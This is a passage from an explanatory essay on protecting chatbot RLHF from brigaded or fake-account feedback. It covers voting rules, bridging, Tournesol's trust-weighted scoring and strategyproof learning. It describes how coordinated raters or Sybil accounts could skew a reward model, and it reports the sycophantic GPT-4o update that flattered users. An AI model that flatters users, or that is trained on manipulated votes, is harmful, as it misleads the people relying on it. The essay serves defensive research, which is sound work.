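Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At 20 comparisons an hour, each comparison costs between $1.40 and $4.50, so collecting ten for each of the 2,582 prompts costs between about $36,000 and $116,000. A large developer can easily afford that once, but not ten paid raters for every conversation, and many users would not want strangers reading their conversations.

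A developer could instead occasionally show shared prompts to its ordinary users. Their choices would place them on a viewpoint axis, which would help the developer interpret their other votes. But users can usually tell a shared prompt from their own question, so an attacker could make the choices expected of one side on the shared prompts and then vote for the other side elsewhere. *Gaming Consensus* studied this kind of fabricated agreement on X.

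Another approach is to group similar conversations and treat each group as one item. If 200 people ask about rent control, their votes could show whether users on both sides like how the model handles the subject. Choosing the size of the groups is difficult. Sorting a thousand rated conversations into 500 groups gives only two ratings per group. Sorting them into 20 groups gives 50 each, but each group then mixes good answers with bad ones. People also phrase questions differently depending on their politics, so the two sides may not be judging the same thing.

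The largest group of answers whose ratings can be combined is everything that one version of a model writes. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update did roughly this, since many users judged the same new version. A developer that knew its users' viewpoints could require a new version to rate well with users on both sides before releasing it. That would stop an update that pleased only one political camp, but not one that flattered everyone.

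A developer can also train a model to predict how different types of people would rate an answer that only one person has seen. The predictions fill in the missing cells of the table without more human ratings, but they can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting a reward model to take a group's perspective wasn't enough to fix this.

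Errors are likely to be worst for small groups, which are also the easiest to infiltrate, as they are in Polis. If a type of user has only 50 real raters, 50 fake accounts could supply half the data about what those users like.

### What the learned axis would measure

Even with enough overlap, the algorithm might find the wrong disagreement. The viewpoint axis on X is mostly political because so many of the posts are. People also ask chatbots to fix code and write emails, so users' strongest disagreement might be about how long answers should be.

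Bridging would then reward answers that satisfy both people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones. If a political brigade had members in both groups, its ratings would look like agreement between opponents. The same could happen on X if the brigade's cause had supporters on both the left and the right.

An axis for tone would have the same weakness. An axis for willingness to refuse would be more relevant to safety, since it would separate users who want fewer refusals from those who want more caution. But both groups may accept a partial answer to a dangerous request, and that answer can still be dangerous.

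A developer could choose the axis in advance. Zhang and colleagues used two that political scientists had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences clustered around balanced answers, but many people in each country clearly leaned one way or the other. Choosing the axis in advance avoids the problem with length, but it lets the developer decide which disagreements matter.

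The answers have to differ along that axis too, or we can't learn anything about it from the votes. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that they nearly always wrote secular, self-expressive answers in English. When a model answered an everyday prompt four separate times, on average only 15 percent of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, and 30 percent included one that emphasized security. Asking for four answers with diverse values in a single request raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

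When the researchers fine-tuned models toward a particular value using ordinary sets of answers, the new models did barely better than chance against the originals. Models trained on the more varied sets won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and graded the results, so this is good evidence of what the data can teach a model but weak evidence of what people would like.

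### Adding a voting rule to RLHF

Standard RLHF already combines people's preferences, although nobody chooses the rule explicitly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a single reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For a single pair of answers, the difference in reward that best fits the data depends only on the number of votes for each. If 70 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in A's favor. If 60 hostile accounts then vote for B, the difference becomes ln(70/90), or about −0.25, and training starts to favor B.

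Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, propose choosing the rule deliberately. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They start from a version of RLHF with four steps:

1. Collect prompts and several possible answers to each.
2. Have one person rank the answers to each prompt.
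3. Train a reward model on the rankings.
4. Use its scores as rewards to train the language model.

Their first option adds a voting rule between steps 2 and 3. The rule combines several people's rankings of the same answers, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. Live chatbot feedback lacks the overlapping rankings this requires.

The second option adds the rule between steps 3 and 4. The reward model learns to predict each person's ratings from that person's characteristics. For each new answer, the model predicts the ratings that a simulated, representative sample of the population would give, and the rule combines them into one reward. Li and colleagues proposed a version of this, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, for training note writers. It uses the note score as the rule.

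Conitzer and colleagues also describe skipping the reinforcement learning and holding a simulated vote each time someone asks a question. With 20 candidate answers and 100 simulated raters, that would take 2,000 predicted ratings per question.

The choice of rule matters a lot. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three answers.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
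| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Because these results form a cycle, the method leaves out the closest one, A's win over B, and B wins.

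Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count. The Borda count is easy to manipulate. If two of the nine people who prefer B falsely rank C last, C drops to 23 points and B wins with 24.

They don't recommend one rule for every purpose, and they don't test any rule on a language model. They raise the possibility of giving more weight to raters who are more experienced or more highly rated, which would be a form of rater reputation. This would break the democratic norm that every vote counts equally, and they leave open whether that norm should apply to AI training.

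### How Tournesol limits each voter

Tournesol, a public project that ranks YouTube videos, shows how a system can limit each person's influence without knowing anyone's viewpoint. Participants see two videos and say which they would recommend more widely, and by how much. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that turns these comparisons into scores. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, an average of only about 11 appearances per video.

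The software first estimates how each user would score the videos they compared, and then puts everyone's scores on a common scale. To combine the users' scores for one video, the basic method chooses the number z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ w_u |z − x_u|

where x_u is user u's score for the video, w_u is the weight of that user's vote, and L sets how much influence one vote can have. The second part alone would give the weighted median. The first part is a penalty for moving away from zero, the score of a video that nobody has rated.

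You can think of the formula as a tug-of-war. Each user pulls z toward their own score with a force equal to their weight, however far away that score is. The penalty pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L. If nobody's score is exactly at z, the forces balance when

z = L × (total weight of users above z − total weight of users below z)

Suppose we add a user with weight w, who pulls z with a force of at most w. The penalty's force changes by 1/L for each unit z moves, and the other users never pull z further from its old position. The new user can therefore move z by at most L·w, whatever score they give the video.

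With L set at 0.1, as on Tournesol, suppose each supporter scores a video at 0.6 and each opponent scores it at −1.

| Votes | Ordinary weighted average | Limited score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 supporter | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 supporters | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 supporters | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 supporters, 3 opponents | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 10 supporters, 5 opponents | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 10 supporters, 50 opponents with a tenth of a vote each | 0.07 | 0.50 |

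Three opponents have no effect on the limited score because the ten supporters still outweigh the opponents and the penalty combined. Five opponents lower the limited score by 0.1 and the ordinary average by more than 0.5.

The first two rows show the disadvantage. A good video needs six full votes to reach 0.6, and would need 60 if L were 0.01. *Robust Sparse Voting*, which introduced the formula, has the same tradeoff in its main guarantee, because the number of voters needed to recover opinions that everyone shares grows in proportion to 1/L.

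Tournesol also changes the formula to estimate roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median. If 60 percent of a large group score a video at 1 and the other 40 percent at −1, the median is 1 but the 20th percentile is −1. This is a crude form of bridging without an axis, because it holds back any video that a sizable minority dislikes. It also gives a brigade with a little more than a fifth of the votes considerable power to bury a video.

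### Trust and voting weights

Because this limit applies to each account, someone could still gain influence by creating many fake (Sybil) accounts. To prevent this, Tournesol bases each account's weight on trust. An account gets full trust if its owner confirms an email address from an organization that doesn't hand out addresses freely. For example, a World Health Organization address counts, but one from the public email service Proton does not.

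Trusted users can vouch for others. Someone with full trust who vouches for n people passes 0.8/(5 + n) to each of them, about 0.13 if they vouch for one person and 0.05 if they vouch for ten. A trusted user who vouched for 1,000 fake accounts would directly give them less than 0.8 of a vote in total. The fake accounts could also vouch for each other, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust to the system.

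Accounts without trust still get a small vote. For each video, Tournesol caps the total extra voting weight of insufficiently trusted accounts at two plus a tenth of the raters' combined trust. If the trusted votes on a video add up to ten, 1,000 untrusted accounts share three votes, or 0.003 each. Together they can move the score by at most 0.3, and another 9,000 accounts wouldn't raise that limit.

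This is a strong defense against Sybil accounts, but honest newcomers share the same three votes with them. If ten of the 1,000 accounts belong to real people, those people have 0.03 of a vote between them. Unlike reputation in the Influence Limiter, Tournesol's trust score doesn't rise when someone's ratings turn out to be right. It is mainly evidence that an account belongs to a separate person, so it wouldn't stop real, trusted people from organizing a campaign.

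Applying Tournesol's formula directly to a chatbot wouldn't work well. An answer with one rater could never score above 0.1, so the formula would limit hostile votes mainly by ignoring nearly all votes. The limit also applies to each score separately, so someone who rated 500 answers about one company could move each score by 0.1, and a reward model trained on the scores might learn the pattern. A chatbot developer would also need to cap each user's total effect on training, for example by dividing one vote among all the answers the user rates.

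### Raters who exaggerate

Limiting raters' influence doesn't make them honest. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it a 6. Reporting 3 honestly makes the average 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 the person wanted. The median is 6 either way, so lying about a single score gains nothing.

Training a language model is harder to protect, because each answer has many qualities and people care about different ones. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to steer the final model toward their own preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by answering dishonestly.

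One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. Say the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about sources. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each rater, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0 to the second. A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity, their reported value for A falls to 0 and A's total falls to 0.5. B then wins, and the first rater gains 0.25 while the second loses 0.5.

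Raters can provably manipulate two existing methods for learning from varied preferences. MaxMin-RLHF tries to make the least satisfied rater as happy as possible, which is close to the aim of bridging and gives people a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. The other method tries to maximize average satisfaction, and in the worst case a single dishonest rater can make the trained model almost worthless to everyone.

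With k raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the satisfaction that the best model would provide, or 1 percent for 100 raters. This follows from a classic result about voting, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one voter and the other 99 want the opposite, only that one voter is satisfied. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

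Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate resistance to lying. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median across raters for each feature, and picks the model that does best under the least favorable estimates within the margin of error. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons the rater has made, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons from every rater.

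For live feedback, this guarantee is probably too weak to be useful. The median participant in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, likely far more than most chatbot users would make. With ten features, √(10/67) is about 0.39. With a thousand features, still few for a language model, √(1000/67) is about 3.9, which is more than the whole range if satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

The method also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently, but a shorter answer usually has room for fewer sources. The guarantee covers one rater who lies alone, not a brigade whose members lie together or one person with many accounts. The paper offers proofs rather than experiments on a language model, so it is better evidence about what is impossible than about what would work in practice.

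### What developers have tried

Developers have used a form of rater reputation with the people they hire. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that in research projects from 2022, OpenAI filtered its workers partly by agreement, while Anthropic did not, although it banned a few who provided very poor data. Mishra (2023) writes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that for GPT-4, OpenAI favored workers who agreed with its researchers' preferences. Using researchers as the standard prevents a brigade from defining what makes a rater's record good, but it also filters out people who disagree with the company for good reasons.

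*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes judging raters by whether their answers are consistent. A developer could exclude raters who fall below a consistency threshold, or give their answers less weight when training the reward model. Like the stability weights proposed for Community Notes, this would not penalize people for unpopular opinions. It would also not penalize scripts that always vote the same way, so it is more useful against careless raters than against organized ones.

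Less evidence supports bridging. There seem to be no published experiments that train a chatbot's reward model to favor answers liked by raters who usually disagree, perhaps because until recently hardly any suitable data existed. The Community Alignment dataset should make such experiments possible. Researchers could train one reward model on pooled votes and another on bridged votes, add hostile raters to both datasets, and compare how much the resulting chatbots' answers change.

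OpenAI did not mention using bridging or rater reputation for live votes in its detailed account of the GPT-4o episode. It planned to improve its tests, listen more closely to expert testers, and be willing to block a release over a model's behavior. No other laboratory is widely known to have disclosed using either method on live feedback. Some may do so privately, since a company has good reasons not to tell attackers how it filters their votes.

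### When users want different answers

A more basic objection to bridging is that a chatbot can answer each person differently, whereas everyone sees the same note on X. It therefore isn't obvious why the answer one user gets should have to please that user's opponents.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users want comfort that draws on their faith, and others want secular advice. Suppose 90 percent of religious users and 30 percent of secular users like the religious answer, the reverse is true of the secular answer, and 65 percent of both groups like a neutral one. Under bridging, everyone would get the neutral answer. Giving each group the answer it prefers would satisfy 90 percent of each group.

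Mishra makes this argument more formally, using a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no voting rule can always both respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people each the final word on some private matter, such as the color of their own walls. Mishra concludes that developers should build models for particular groups of users and publish the voting rules they use.

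The theorem shows that conflicts are possible, not that they will be common, and it applies to choosing one outcome for everybody, so it is a weaker objection than it first seems. A chatbot that adapts to each user avoids much of the problem. However, Conitzer and colleagues point out that separate models for separate groups could divide people unnecessarily, and that some institutions, such as the US federal government, may need one system for everyone.

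Agreement is more valuable when an answer affects other people or when the model has no information about the user. A scammer's preference for help with a scam shouldn't count for much, even in a private conversation. Facts, such as the date of an election, are the same for both parties. A new user has to get some default, so one that people on different sides can accept is a reasonable choice.

This suggests letting users decide how long, formal or religious their own answers are, while shared rules determine what the model will refuse and how it handles facts. The public could help choose those rules, as in Anthropic's Polis experiment. OpenAI moved partly in this direction after the GPT-4o update, when it promised more personalization and more user control over ChatGPT's behavior.

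Personalization would also remove much of the reason for brigading. If a vote affects only the voter's own answers, someone who uses 10,000 fake accounts to reward praise for a company will change only the answers those accounts receive.

But a user's votes can make the model worse for that user. Someone who always rewards agreement could end up with their own version of the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI found that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. The limits would therefore have to cover flattery and encouragement of impulsive decisions, and thumbs-up votes are a poor way to set them.

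Live votes may be more useful for finding problems than for deciding what to reward. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could look for subjects that get an unusual number of thumbs-downs, write test prompts about them that contain no private details, and show the answers to a panel of ten randomly chosen people. A brigade could still waste the panel's time by voting down good answers, but its votes would no longer train the model directly. At the rates in the earlier example, checking 1,000 answers this way would cost between $14,000 and $45,000.
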